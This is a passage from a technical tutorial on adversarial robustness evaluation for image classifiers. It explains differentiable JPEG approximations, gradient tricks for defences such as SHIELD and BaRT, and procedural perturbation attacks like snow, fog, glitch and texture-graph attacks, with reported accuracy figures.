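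Rounding can erase a change or enlarge it. If the noise lowers the coefficient of 37 by 1, the quotient is 3.6 and the decoder still returns 40. If the noise lowers it by 3, the quotient is 3.4 and the decoder returns 30, so rounding has turned a change of 3 into a change of 10. An effective attack pushes coefficients just across such boundaries. The exact derivative is zero on both sides of a boundary, so it can't be used to find them.

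### Replacements for rounding

Write ⌊x⌉ for the whole number nearest to x. Shin and Song replaced rounding with a cubic:

r(x) = ⌊x⌉ + (x − ⌊x⌉)³

Its slope is 3(x − ⌊x⌉)², and it differs from true rounding by at most 0.125. A smoother alternative subtracts a sine wave:

r(x) = x − sin(2πx)/2π

*Invertible Image Signal Processing* (2021) uses a Fourier series instead, which follows the staircase more closely as it gains terms. With ten terms it is

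r(x) = x − Σ (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ · sin(2πkx)/(kπ), for k from 1 to 10

The straight-through estimator rounds exactly in the forward pass and treats rounding as the identity in the backward pass. *JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) describes a noise-based method that adds a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 instead of rounding. The table shows each method applied to the coefficient of 37 with a quantization table entry of 10, so x = 37/10 = 3.7.

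| Method | Value at 3.7 | Slope at 3.7 | Slope elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rounding | 4 | 0 | 0, undefined at the jumps |
| Straight-through | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Cubic | 3.973 | 0.27 | 0 at whole numbers, 0.75 halfway between |
| Sine | 3.85 | 1.31 | 0 at whole numbers, 2 halfway between |
| Fourier, ten terms | 3.98 | 1.00 | from −4.6 to 21 |
| Noise | 3.2 to 4.2 | 1 | 1 |

The relative sizes of the slopes matter most, since PGD's sign function discards the overall size of the gradient. The straight-through estimator gives all coefficients the same slope. In the backward pass, the division by Q then cancels the multiplication by Q, and the cosine transform cancels its inverse. The gradient therefore passes back through JPEG unchanged, apart from clipping and some smoothing from the colour averaging. Information about which frequencies survive compression enters only through the forward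 pass, because the classifier receives the compressed image.

The cubic has a larger slope for coefficients closer to a rounding boundary. A fine pattern with a coefficient of 3 and a table entry of 100 has x = 0.03 and a slope of 0.0027, and noise would have no effect on the rounded value until it raised the coefficient to 50. A coefficient at x = 0.45 is close to a boundary, and its slope is 0.61, or 225 times as large. The sine's slope is also larger near a boundary.

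However, both slopes are zero at whole numbers. If an image has already been compressed with JPEG at the same quality and not resized since, nearly all its coefficients are close to whole numbers. The cubic would then weight them according to the small errors left by pixel rounding. Starting the search from random noise moves the coefficients away from whole numbers.

With the Fourier series, a small change in the coefficient can even reverse the direction of the search, because the slope is 1 at x = 4 but −1 at x = 3.95. The noise method has a sensible slope but a poor forward pass. It turns the coefficient of 3 with table entry 100 into anything from −47 to 53, whereas real JPEG returns 0.

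#### Floors and remainders

Other discrete steps can use the same formulas. Rounding x down to a whole number is the same as rounding x − 0.5 to the nearest one, except at isolated points, so a cubic approximation of rounding also gives one for the floor. Reich uses the floor approximation for the steps that round the quantisation table down.

Remainders, such as the one in the hue formula, need no surrogate because their slope is already 1 between jumps, and adding a surrogate distorts that slope. The remainder of x after division by m is x − m⌊x/m⌋, so applying the straight-through estimator to the floor reduces the slope to 1 − 1 = 0. The cubic floor leaves a slope between 0.25 and 1, but shifts the remainder by up to m/8, or 45° of hue on a colour wheel.

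### Exact or smooth in the forward pass

Athalye and colleagues generalised the straight-through estimator as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real, non-differentiable step h on the forward pass and uses the derivative of a smooth approximation g on the backward pass. The straight-through estimator is the case g(x) = x. Shin and Song instead used a smooth approximation, their cubic, on both passes.

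If g replaces h in both the forward and backward passes, the search follows the exact gradient of an approximation to the model under attack. BPDA replaces h only in the backward pass, so the classifier receives the correct image. However, the vector it computes in place of the gradient may not be the gradient of any function, so even a very small step might lower the loss.

Reich compared the smooth version with the version that has an exact forward pass, using derivatives from the same cubic for both. He attacked a ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet images with ten gradient steps and an L∞ limit of 3/255, and averaged accuracy over all quality settings from 1 to 99. The smooth version left 14.4% accuracy and the exact version left 15.0%. With a limit of 9/255, the figures were 6.5% and 7.2%. But a single step of 9/255 worked very slightly better with the exact forward pass.

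The choice of derivative made a much larger difference. With exact rounding in the forward pass, Reich reports 25.3% accuracy using the constant slope of the straight-through estimator and 7.2% using the slope of the cubic. The caption gives a limit of 3/255 for both figures, but elsewhere he reports 7.2% for 9/255. The constant-slope figure probably belongs to 3/255, because another approximation with a constant slope scored 25.7% at that limit. The fair comparison is then 25.3% against 15.0% for the cubic, which is still a gap of about ten points.

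#### Learned stand-ins

The stand-in g can also be a neural network trained to imitate the transformation. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, tested this on BaRT, a defence that applies a random sequence of image transformations before classifying. BaRT's developers had evaluated it with learned stand-ins and reported strong robustness. Sitawarin and colleagues rebuilt the defence on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD at a perturbation limit of 16/255, averaging gradients over random transformations. The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent.

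| Derivatives used in the attack | All 26 transformations | The 21 differentiable ones |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Learned stand-ins for most | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity for all | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact where available, learned stand-ins elsewhere | 25.2 | not applicable |
| Exact for all | not applicable | 26.1 |

The learned stand-ins did worse than treating every transformation as the identity. One reason is that each output pixel of a stand-in depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away, so it could not imitate a crop that moves content much further across a 224-pixel image. Sitawarin and colleagues also suggest two other causes. The networks had trained on clean images but received partly transformed ones during the attack, and one bad derivative in a chain can make the whole gradient inaccurate.

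The practical rule is to use exact derivatives where they exist and approximations elsewhere. For JPEG, this means approximating only the rounding instead of training a network to imitate the whole codec.

In the rest of their study, Sitawarin and colleagues put smooth replacements into the defence itself, including one based on Shin and Song's method. This gives exact gradients but changes the system under test, so a score for a defence with smooth compression may not apply to one with real compression.

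### Making the simulation more accurate

Most differentiable versions of JPEG focused on rounding the coefficients. Reich and colleagues found that these versions left out other steps, which causes large errors at low quality settings. They did not round down the scale factor or the quantization table entries, and they did not clip those entries to the range from 1 to 255. Some also did not clip the decoded pixels.

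At quality 1, for example, the scaling formula turns a table entry of 10 into 500, which standard JPEG clips to 255. A coefficient of 200 then becomes 0.78, rounds to 1 and decodes to 255. Without the clip, it becomes 0.4 and rounds to 0. The errors are smaller at higher qualities. At quality 75, Shin and Song's simplified scaling turns an entry of 11 into 5.5, where the standard gives 6. Their appendix also prints 10 for a fine pattern whose entry in the standard table is 101, so an implementer should copy the table from the standard.

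Reich and colleagues made all of these steps differentiable. For clipping, they use a slope of 0.001 outside the allowed range, so pixels there still pass back some gradient. The formula in Reich's thesis multiplies the whole value by 0.001, which would turn a pixel of 300 into 0.3. A working version takes the limit of 255 and adds 0.001 times the excess, giving 255.045.

If the attacker fixes the quality in advance, the table is a constant that ordinary integer code can compute exactly, without surrogates. The smooth floor and clip for the table matter only when the attacker searches over the quality or the table.

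Reich and colleagues measured accuracy by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic scale where 10 decibels (dB) more means a tenth of the mean squared error. The variant that used an exact forward pass and the cubic's slope in the backward pass came closer to real JPEG than the best earlier method by 3.47 dB on average (roughly half the squared error) and by 9.51 dB at qualities from 1 to 10 (roughly one-ninth). Clipping the table helped mostly at low quality, while clipping the output helped at all qualities.

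The attacks improved much less. Under the ten-step attack with a limit of 3/255, Shin and Song's original approximation left 15.1% accuracy, compared with 14.4% for the new smooth version. The figures were 9.0% and 8.0% at qualities from 1 to 10. An accurate copy of JPEG is useful, but Shin and Song's 2017 approximation already gave the attack most of its strength.

Changing only the rounding function had a far larger effect. Each attack in the next table uses the new smooth version of JPEG with a different approximation of rounding. Reich measured the accuracy with real JPEG compression.

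| Approximation | Accuracy, qualities 1–99 | Accuracy, qualities 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic | 14.4% | 8.0% |
| Sigmoid | 20.3% | 6.3% |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 22.5% | 15.2% |
| Constant slope of 0.1 | 25.7% | 22.4% |
| Fourier, ten terms | 39.5% | 20.2% |

Without an attack, accuracy was 66.8% over the full quality range and 33.4% at the lowest qualities. The cubic is the best default, although the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped step, was better under strong compression. Reich attributes the Fourier series' poor results to its reversals of direction. The Fourier series imitated real JPEG about as well as several of the other approximations did, so an approximation can match JPEG's output well without providing a useful gradient.

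#### What a nonzero gradient proves

Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) use the straight-through estimator in *MetaCloak-JPEG* to add protective noise to portraits. The noise is meant to make a deepfake model trained on the portraits fail, and it has to survive the compression that social networks apply. They measured a gradient norm of exactly zero through standard JPEG. With the estimator, norms ranged from 10⁴ to 10⁹ and every pixel had a nonzero gradient.

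This confirms that the estimator lets a gradient through. The size of the norm says nothing about whether the direction is useful.

Fardin and colleagues argue that the gradient leads the search to put noise into the frequencies that survive compression. At quality 50, they found that 56.5% of high-frequency energy survived, compared with at least 95% of low-frequency energy. But the straight-through estimator uses the same slope for every frequency, so any such shift must come from the forward pass. Their proof of concept covers four images and compares the method with one that ignores JPEG, not with another surrogate, so it is not evidence that the straight-through estimator was a good choice. They also describe their work as the first to make noise robust to JPEG by sending gradients through compression, but Shin and Song did this nine years earlier.

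### When the attacker does not know the quality

An attack tuned to one quality setting often fails at others, because each setting puts the rounding boundaries in different places. Lowering the coefficient from 37 to 34 changes the decoded value from 40 to 30 at quality 50. At quality 25 the table entry is 20, so both values round to 2 after division and the decoder returns 40 either way.

Shin and Song measured this on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, ten gradient steps and a limit of 1/255. The table shows accuracy in percent.

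| Gradient computed through | No compression | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 60.2 |
| The plain classifier | 1.6 | 34.6 | 47.4 | 52.0 |
| JPEG at quality 25 | 62.2 | 51.8 | 46.6 | 12.9 |
| All four settings together | 9.1 | 18.0 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

The attack through quality 25 barely affected the uncompressed classifier. To cover all four settings, Shin and Song added up their gradients with the weights

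wᵢ = 1 − exp(Lᵢ) / Σ exp(Lⱼ)

where Lᵢ is the loss at setting i. Settings that the attack has not yet fooled have a low loss and therefore get more weight. The combined attack is the best general choice in the table, but it is weaker at each setting than an attack that knows the setting in advance. With a limit of 3/255 it did much better, leaving between 1.0% and 10.6% accuracy.

The same approach works when the defender chooses the quality at random. SHIELD, a defence published in 2018, compresses different patches of an image at random qualities of 20, 40, 60 or 80 and takes a majority vote among four classifiers. Its developers argued that the attacker could get no useful gradient through the compression. In *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models*, Cornelius, Das and colleagues (2019) used Shin and Song's approximation and averaged the raw scores of all four classifiers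 over all four qualities, which also made the vote differentiable by approximation. After 20 steps of PGD with a limit of 16/255, SHIELD classified 17 of 1,000 images correctly. For 643 of the 1,000, it returned the label the attacker had chosen, the one the model had considered least likely.

Averaging over quality settings multiplies the computation needed for each step. In *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025) instead query the target system once per image and search for the quality setting that best suits the attack. They build on the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for a small successful change instead of fixing a limit on its size in advance. With JPEG simulated at one fixed quality, the attack succeeded on 66.4% of images at quality 80 but 13.1% at 70 and 11.5% at 90. With their compression adaptation search,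 it succeeded on 64% to 66% at all three. Average distortion also rose from 0.068 to 0.121, so the two versions differ in visibility as well as in how they handle quality. No one has yet compared how much computation the search needs with how much Shin and Song's method needs.

An attacker may also be able to estimate the setting. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) derives the quality value for its simulated JPEG from data on the platform it targets. An attacker who knows only a range can sample from it. Fardin and colleagues start at quality 95 and gradually extend the range down to 50 over the first half of the search, because they found that strong compression at the start made the gradients too noisy.

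### Scoring with the real codec

The final attack must be scored with a real JPEG encoder and decoder, no matter how the attacker obtains the gradient. A search can exploit small differences between simulated and real JPEG compression, and the resulting image may then fool the model only when the compression is simulated. *Hiding Images into Images with Real-world Robustness* (2021) describes a similar failure in training, where networks overfit to a fixed JPEG simulator and then perform poorly on real JPEG files.

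The same quality setting can mean different amounts of compression in a simulator and in the standard codec. At quality 50, the simulator in *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019) distorts images about as much as the standard codec does at quality 80. An evaluator who used this simulator and reported a model as "robust at quality 50" would have tested it against much milder compression than the standard codec applies at that setting.

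Shin and Song scored their attacks with TensorFlow's JPEG encoder and decoder, and Reich used OpenCV's. To score an attack this way, an evaluator rounds the attacked image to 8-bit pixel values and checks that it is still within ε of the original. The evaluator then compresses and decompresses the image with the software named in the threat model, and counts the attack as a success only if the classifier gets the decompressed image wrong.

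Accuracy under the simulated JPEG is also worth recording. If the attack succeeds in simulation but fails on real JPEG, the approximation is probably the reason, and the accuracy on real JPEG is weak evidence of robustness. Rerunning the search with another surrogate, or with an exact forward pass, is an easy check.

The threat model for ImageNet-UA's coefficient attack has no compression after the attack, so the evaluator should classify the decoded image directly and save it in a lossless format such as PNG. Saving it as a JPEG would round the coefficients again and could remove the perturbation before classification.

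## Glitch, weather, noise and occlusion attacks

JPEG has one main discrete step, the rounding of coefficients, but a program that draws snow or a corrupted video frame usually has several. It generates random numbers, picks places for shapes, tests whether each pixel lies inside a shape, and copies pixels by whole-number offsets. Kaufmann and colleagues turned many such programs into attacks for ImageNet-UA, using several methods that each leave some part of the effect outside the search. For some effects they fix a random layout and optimise only the intensities. For others they optimise the inputs of a smooth formula, blend the image with an altered copy, or optimise the size of a shape or the distance it moves.

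### Fixing the layout and optimising intensities

#### Snow

In the snow attack, a filter turns each nonzero entry of a mostly empty array into a flake. Suppose flake i has position pᵢ and brightness δᵢ, the filter has shape k, and the flakes simply add to the image. Before clipping, the result is

x′(p) = x(p) + Σ δᵢ · k(p − pᵢ)

With g(p) again for the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel p, the chain rule gives

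∂L/∂δᵢ = Σ g(p) · k(p − pᵢ)

so the gradient for a flake is a weighted sum of the pixel gradients underneath it. PGD brightens the flake if that sum is positive and dims it if the sum is negative.

The same formula gives a nonzero derivative for the empty entries. A search that used those derivatives would fill the array with faint spots, producing blurred pixel noise instead of snow. The implementation therefore has to hold the empty entries at zero, for example by multiplying the array by a fixed mask of zeros and ones.

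In an earlier version of the attack, Kang and colleagues also optimised the direction of the snowfall and drew the flake intensities from an exponential distribution, which they describe as essential for making the attack fast and differentiable. The distribution produces many faint flakes and a few bright ones. It probably replaced the hard threshold that ordinary snow generators use to clear most of the image, because such a threshold would block the gradient. In their example images, the flakes became fainter during optimisation but fooled the classifier more effectively than heavy random snow.

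The search behind the reported worst case does not optimize the flake positions. If no flake happens to cover a bird's beak, the search cannot hide the beak, although an attacker who controlled the positions would put a flake there. An evaluator can partly compensate by repeating the attack with several random layouts and keeping the worst result for each image.

The image is differentiable with respect to the flakes' positions if the program stores those positions as real numbers and draws each flake as a soft-edged spot. Moving a spot then changes pixels according to the slope of its profile k, but the gradient still covers only the pixels under the flake, so it cannot move the flake toward a distant part of the image where the model is weak. *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2022) uses a differentiable renderer that places flakes in a three-dimensional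 scene and gives them realistic motion. The attack targets models that estimate how each pixel moves between two video frames, so the flakes have to move plausibly between frames, a constraint that a flat array of flakes does not impose.

#### Gabor noise

Gabor noise covers the image with small patches of stripes. Each patch is a copy of a kernel, a wave that fades away from its centre:

k(u, v) = exp(−πa²(u² + v²)) · cos(2πF(u cos ω + v sin ω))

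Here a sets how quickly the stripes fade, F sets their frequency, and ω sets their direction. As with snow, the program assigns random strengths to a few points in an empty array and draws a kernel at each point.

The two versions of the attack optimise different parts of this formula. In the earlier version, Kang and colleagues optimised properties of the kernel, such as its orientation and bandwidth, and normalised the variance of the noise to keep its contrast steady when the kernel changes. In the later version, Kaufmann and colleagues optimised the array of strengths, with an L∞ limit of 0.04 for the medium-strength attack and 100 steps of size 0.0025.

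The later choice is easier to optimise by gradient, because the image is linear in the strengths. Apart from clipping, the attack then adds no hills or valleys of its own to the loss surface. The orientation ω, however, enters through a cosine. With a frequency of 0.1 cycles per pixel, turning the kernel by about 14° swaps light and dark stripes 20 pixels from its centre, so a search over ω can easily stop at a low local maximum. Optimising only the strengths avoids this problem, but the search no longer looks for the most harmful stripe direction or spacing.

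#### Kaleidoscope

Kaleidoscope draws randomly coloured polygons over the image, then optimises each polygon's fill colour and the lightness of each pixel on its border. The gradient for one channel of a fill colour is the sum of g over the polygon's interior, and in a big polygon the positive and negative terms largely cancel. The border pixels change independently, so their gradients don't cancel. At the medium limit of 0.1, changing the borders amounts to a pixel attack of about 25/255 confined to the outlines, which is more than six times the usual 4/255.

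The search does not change the positions of the polygons' corners. Moving a corner changes which pixels the polygon covers, and differentiating that change would require the edge term from the section on spatial attacks. This omission is serious because random polygons cause most of the drop in score before any optimisation, as an earlier section showed. The reported worst case covers only the best recolouring of one random arrangement, and trying a few more arrangements might lower the score further than taking many more gradient steps.

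Training a ResNet-50 against L∞ noise of 8/255 raised its accuracy from 0.1% to 15.6% under the snow attack, but only from 0.0% to 0.7% under Kaleidoscope and from 0.9% to 1.2% under Gabor. The gain under Kaleidoscope was probably small because resistance to small optimised changes helps little against large polygons that hide the object.

#### Prison and Edge

Prison places grey bars across the image and optimises only the pixels inside them. If m is 1 on the bars and 0 elsewhere,

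x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · (grey + δ)

so the gradient with respect to δ is the ordinary pixel gradient multiplied by the mask. The medium limit of 0.03 lets a bar pixel differ from grey by about 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The bars hide the same part of the picture whatever the search does, so the control for this attack is a run with plain grey bars. Their number, width and position remain outside the search.

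Edge takes its mask from a Canny edge detector, which marks pixels where brightness changes sharply. It then applies ordinary PGD to the marked pixels, with a limit of 0.1. The detector contains thresholds with no useful derivative, but it can run once on the clean image before the search starts, so PGD can treat its output as a constant. An attack can use any discrete computation this way if the computation depends only on the clean image.

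### Optimising the inputs of a smooth generator

Flakes have random positions in generators that sum kernels at random points, a method that *End-to-End Procedural Material Capture with Proxy-Free Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Li, Shi and Matusik, 2023) calls sparse convolution noise. Other generators put a random number at every point of a regular grid and fill in the rest by averaging or interpolation. The grid numbers are a natural choice for δ, since there are no random positions to fix.

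#### Wood

Wood overlays rings like those of a tree trunk. Kaufmann and colleagues compute them from concentric sine waves,

F(x, y) = sin(√(x² + y²))

and optimise the inputs to the waves. Moving the coordinates fed to the formula bends the rings. With r for the distance from the centre, the derivative with respect to a horizontal shift is cos(r) · x/r. It is largest where a ring changes from light to dark and zero on the crest of a wave, so the search mostly moves the boundaries between rings. At the exact centre x/r is 0/0, and an implementation needs a small constant in the denominator.

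The medium limit is 0.05, with 80 steps of 0.005, and its effect depends on the ring spacing. In the formula as written, one full ring is 2π wide, so a shift of 0.05 moves the pattern by less than 1% of a ring. If the image runs from −1 to 1 and has ten rings between the centre and the edge, the same shift is half a ring, enough to turn a crest into a trough. Changing the ring spacing therefore changes the strength of the attack. The centre of the rings, their spacing and the opacity of the overlay stay fixed, so a robust model may still fail on finer grain or an off-centre knot.

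#### Fog

Computer graphics programs often draw fog with the diamond-square algorithm, which builds a cloudy texture from coarse to fine:

1. Give the four corners of a square grid starting values.
2. Set the centre of each square to the average of its four corners plus a random offset.
3. Set the midpoint of each side to the average of the points around it plus another random offset.
4. Reduce the scale of the offsets and repeat steps 2 and 3 on the smaller squares until every point has a value.

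The fog attack optimises parameters of this algorithm. If these parameters are the random offsets, the remaining operations are all averages and sums, so the fog is linear in δ.

A single line of points shows how the gradient behaves. If the ends are 0.2 and 0.6, the midpoint is their average plus an offset, or 0.4 + δ₁. The point halfway between the left end and the midpoint is the average of those two plus its own offset, or 0.3 + 0.5δ₁ + δ₂. Changing δ₁ moves both points, while changing δ₂ affects only the second point's neighbourhood. On a full image, the first offsets therefore control broad banks of fog and the last control single pixels.

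A 224 × 224 image fits inside a grid of 257 × 257 points, which the generator fills in eight rounds. If the scale of the offsets halves each round, the scale in the last round is 1/128 of that in the first. Kaufmann and colleagues put an L∞ limit on the unscaled offsets, set at 0.5 for medium strength. This limit then allows large changes to the fog banks but only very small ones to the fine grain, so the fog stays smooth without the extra filter that the blur and mix attacks need.

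The search does not change how quickly the offsets shrink, which determines whether the fog looks smooth or patchy. A flat fog map also ignores depth, although real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A classifier could score well under flat fog and still fail when real fog hides the background but leaves the foreground clear. *Distracting Downpour* (2023), which optimises fog, snow, rain and sparks against motion-estimation models, criticises earlier attacks on such models for ignoring scene geometry.

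The two versions of ImageNet-UA use different budgets even for attacks with the same name. Kang and colleagues' code for the first version lists fog budgets from 128 to 8,192, whereas the later paper uses 0.3 to 0.7.

#### Fractional Brownian motion

Fractional Brownian motion, or FBM, adds several layers of Perlin noise with different frequencies. Perlin noise gives each point i of a grid a vector vᵢ, which sets the direction and steepness of the noise there. At a pixel p, the program combines the four surrounding grid points:

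noise(p) = Σ wᵢ(p) · (vᵢ · (p − pᵢ))

The weights wᵢ vary smoothly between the grid points. In one dimension, with grid points one unit apart, the value halfway between them is 0.25v₀ − 0.25v₁. Kaufmann and colleagues optimise the vectors vᵢ, and the derivative of the value at p with respect to vᵢ is wᵢ(p) · (p − pᵢ).

The noise is zero at every grid point, whatever the vectors are, because p − pᵢ is zero there and the other three weights vanish. If each layer has twice the frequency of the one before and all the grids line up, the points of the coarsest grid belong to every finer grid. The attack then has no effect at those points and only a small effect close to them. Shifting the grid would let the attack change those points, but the attack does not optimise the shift, the number of layers or the strength of each layer.

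### Blending with a fixed altered image

An image change that is hard to differentiate can still serve as an attack if the program applies it once, before the search. With b for the altered image and δ for its share,

x′ = (1 − δ) · x + δ · b

The derivative of a pixel with respect to its share is b − x, where b is the altered image and x is the original. For a share that covers a whole region, the derivative of the loss is Σ g · (b − x) over that region, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the blended pixels. Since b is a constant, the program that made it can contain any discrete steps.

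**Pixel.** This attack divides the image into blocks and blends the pixels of each block with their average colour. The search chooses the blending strength δ for each block. Blending multiplies the contrast inside a block by 1 − δ and leaves its average colour unchanged, so the attacker can erase detail but cannot recolour the block. A block of uniform colour, such as plain sky, gets no gradient because blending does not change it.

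The medium budget is an L2 norm of 5. On a grid of 16 × 16 blocks, the attacker can pixelate 25 blocks fully or all 256 blocks by 31%. The L2 limit alone would also permit δ = 5 in a single block, which would invert its detail and magnify it fourfold, so A must also keep each share between 0 and 1. The search does not vary the size or alignment of the blocks. Moving the grid by half a block would average different pixels together and might erase a feature that the original grid left visible.

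**Blur.** Here b is a blurred copy, and the medium limit allows it a share of up to 0.3 at each pixel. The blend resembles a sharp photograph with a soft glow rather than a moderately blurred one, because it keeps 70% of a fine pattern's contrast even if b has lost the pattern completely. Kaufmann and colleagues say the effect approximates motion blur, but a Gaussian filter blurs equally in every direction, while a moving camera blurs along its path. The score covers neither the direction nor the width of the blur. The width could also be an attack parameter, since the weights of a Gaussian filter vary smoothly with it.

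The **texture** attack keeps the outlines of objects and removes the surface detail between them. A Canny detector finds the outlines, the program paints them black, and the search controls how far each remaining pixel moves towards white. If the whitening starts from zero, the medium limit of 0.03 brightens a pixel by at most 0.03, so the black lines account for most of the visible change. The search does not affect those lines, so the unoptimised version is again an essential control.

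Eighty steps of 0.00075 can move a parameter by at most 0.06. Starting from zero, that is enough to cover the medium budget but not the high budget of 0.2, so a high-budget score with these settings may reflect the search's limited range rather than the full budget.

**Mix** blends in an image from another class. Before the smoothing filter, the medium L2 budget of 10 allows the attack to replace a 10 × 10 patch completely or blend 4.5% of the second image into every pixel. The high budget of 40 allows a 40 × 40 patch or an 18% blend. If the patch contains a recognisable part of the other object, a classifier that names that object is not clearly wrong, so the designer has to check that people still give the original label.

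The second image stays fixed during the search. An attacker with a library of images could try many of them and keep the most damaging, but each would require a full PGD run.

### Softening an edge or a jump

#### Polkadot

Polkadot draws circles of random colours at random places and optimises their sizes. As with the outlines of three-dimensional objects, a hard edge gives no gradient for this. Kaufmann and colleagues make the size differentiable, and a common way to do that is to let the colour fade across the edge. For a pixel at distance d from the centre of a circle with radius r, the share of the circle's colour is

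c = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − d)/τ))

where τ sets the width of the soft edge. The share is near 1 inside the circle, ½ on the edge and near 0 outside. Its derivative with respect to r is c(1 − c)/τ. With τ = 1 pixel, this is 0.25 on the edge, 0.045 three pixels away and only 0.00005 ten pixels away.

Summed over all pixels, the derivative is about 2πr, the rate at which the area of a hard-edged circle grows with its radius. The soft edge therefore gives the right total effect, spread over a narrow ring. But pixels outside that ring contribute almost nothing to the gradient. If a circle would have to grow by 20 pixels to cover an animal's eye, and the pixels in between do not affect the classifier, the gradient will not direct the search to enlarge the circle. A larger τ widens the ring but also blurs the dots. The search does not adjust the dots' centres or colours, so it cannot find the best place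 to put a dot.

#### Glitch

The glitch attack imitates the coloured fuzz of a corrupted image. It greys the image, cuts it into horizontal bars, and shifts the red, green and blue channels of each bar separately. In a fully grey image the three channels are identical, so unequal shifts produce coloured fringes wherever brightness changes from left to right.

As with rotations, moving content by whole pixels gives no gradient, and interpolating between neighbouring pixels restores it. The following pseudocode implements the attack this way, with δ as a fraction of the image width W:

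```
function glitch(x, δ, bars, γ):
    x ← (1 − γ) · x + γ · grey(x)        # γ: fixed amount of greying
    for each bar b and colour channel c:
        s ← W · δ[b, c]                  # shift in pixels
        n ← floor(s)                     # whole part
        t ← s − n                        # fractional part
        for each row i in bar b and each column j:
            out[i, j, c] ← (1 − t) · x[i, j − n, c]
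                           + t · x[i, j − n − 1, c]
    return out                           # columns wrap around at the sides
```

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.9, its left neighbour has the value 0.3, and the current shift is 0.4 pixels to the right. Rounding the shift to the nearest whole pixel would give 0.9 for every shift between −0.5 and 0.5, so the derivative would be zero. Interpolation gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, with a derivative of 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6 per pixel of shift. If the loss falls by 2 for each unit of brightness at that pixel, the chain rule gives −2 × −0.6 = +1.2, so PGD increases the shift.

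For the whole bar, the gradient is

∂L/∂δ[b, c] = W · Σ g(i, j, c) · ( x[i, j − n − 1, c] − x[i, j − n, c] )

with the sum over every pixel in the bar. The floor in the code needs no surrogate gradient. When s passes a whole number, n rises by one and t falls from 1 to 0, so the output has no jump.

This gradient depends on pixels one step apart. If the budget is a fraction of the image width, the medium limit of 0.05 allows shifts of about 11 pixels in either direction on a 224-pixel image. A channel may therefore have to cross several local maxima to reach its worst position. Restricting shifts to whole pixels leaves 23 choices for each channel of each bar. Ten bars have 30 channels and more than 10⁴⁰ combinations of shifts, but trying all 23 shifts for one channel at a time takes only 690 runs of the classifier per round. This would be a way to check the gradient search that takes little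 compute.

Interpolation also blurs the bars slightly, unlike a real glitch. If the threat model allows only whole-pixel shifts, the evaluator can search with the interpolated version, then round the final shifts and classify the resulting image again.

The search does not optimize the number of bars, their boundaries or the amount of greying. A boundary that cuts through a face may do more harm than one that passes above it, and the reported worst case covers only the boundaries that the program happened to use. The glitch attack also made images harder for people to recognize than any of the other seven main attacks did. Kaufmann and colleagues' raters chose the correct label for 80.2% of glitched images and 95.4% of clean ones, and they marked 16.0% of glitched images and 4.2% of clean ones as corrupted or ambiguous. Some of a model's errors under this attack are therefore ones that a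 person would also make.

### RenderAttack and texture graphs

Designing these attacks one at a time takes a lot of manual work. *RenderAttack* (Hazra, Bie et al., 2024) instead converts existing procedural texture graphs into 160 new attacks. Artists use these graphs to make materials such as leather, rust or brick for films and games. Each node in a graph is a small image operation that passes its output to the next.

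Hazra and colleagues build on work in differentiable material rendering. Shi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MATch*, had shown how to differentiate such graphs in order to reproduce a photographed material. Their code, mit-gfx's *DiffMat*, reads graphs from Adobe's Substance 3D Designer and converts them into PyTorch programs. One example, for leather, has 43 filter nodes and 127 parameters. The later library by Li and colleagues covers more kinds of node:

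| Part of the graph | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Filters over a neighbourhood | blur, edge detection | convolution, as in a neural network |
| Filters on single pixels | colour curves, blends, thresholds | ordinary per-pixel operations |
| Generators | noise, repeated patterns | fixed in the 2020 library, differentiable in the 2023 one |
| Whole-number settings | number of repetitions | gradient-free search in the 2023 method |

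Shi and colleagues observed that almost every filter node is either a convolution or a per-pixel operation, both of which neural-network software already differentiates. But a hard threshold's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so it needs a soft edge like Polkadot's to provide a useful gradient.

Generators were harder to make differentiable. The main one in Adobe's software divides the canvas into four squares, divides each of those into four, and so on, and draws patterns in the squares at every level. Li and colleagues rebuilt it as a sum of patterns, each with its own brightness and shift, rotation or scaling. The derivative of this sum with respect to a pattern's brightness is the pattern itself, as it is for a snowflake. Fractional Brownian motion is a special case of this generator.

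Shi and colleagues left generators fixed because changing their settings mostly produces another sample of the same material, such as a different piece of the same leather. That reason holds for matching a material's appearance but not for fooling a classifier, because two pieces of leather texture may look equally natural while only one hides the feature the classifier needs. An attack that keeps the generator fixed can't search for that piece, just as a snow attack with fixed flakes can't search for flakes that hide the feature.

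Li and colleagues alternate between gradient steps on the continuous parameters and a gradient-free search over the whole-number parameters. An attacker could search over flake positions, polygon shapes or bar boundaries in the same way. The search would take longer, but the perturbation set would then include the layouts that the ImageNet-UA attacks choose at random.

Hazra and colleagues tested existing robust models on ImageNet-RA, a benchmark made from their new attacks. They found that it challenges these models and covers kinds of attack missing from earlier collections. Automatic conversion does not determine how strong each attack should be. A graph may combine opacities, angles and filter widths, which each need their own limit, and a setting that has little effect in one texture may completely cover the image in another. With 160 attacks, checking that people can still recognise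 the images becomes a large part of the work.

*RenderAttack* appears to have no direct successor yet. Most attacks in the survey by Hull and colleagues use differentiable rendering to change objects in 3D scenes, not to lay procedural textures over photographs.

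## Running the optimiser and checking that it works

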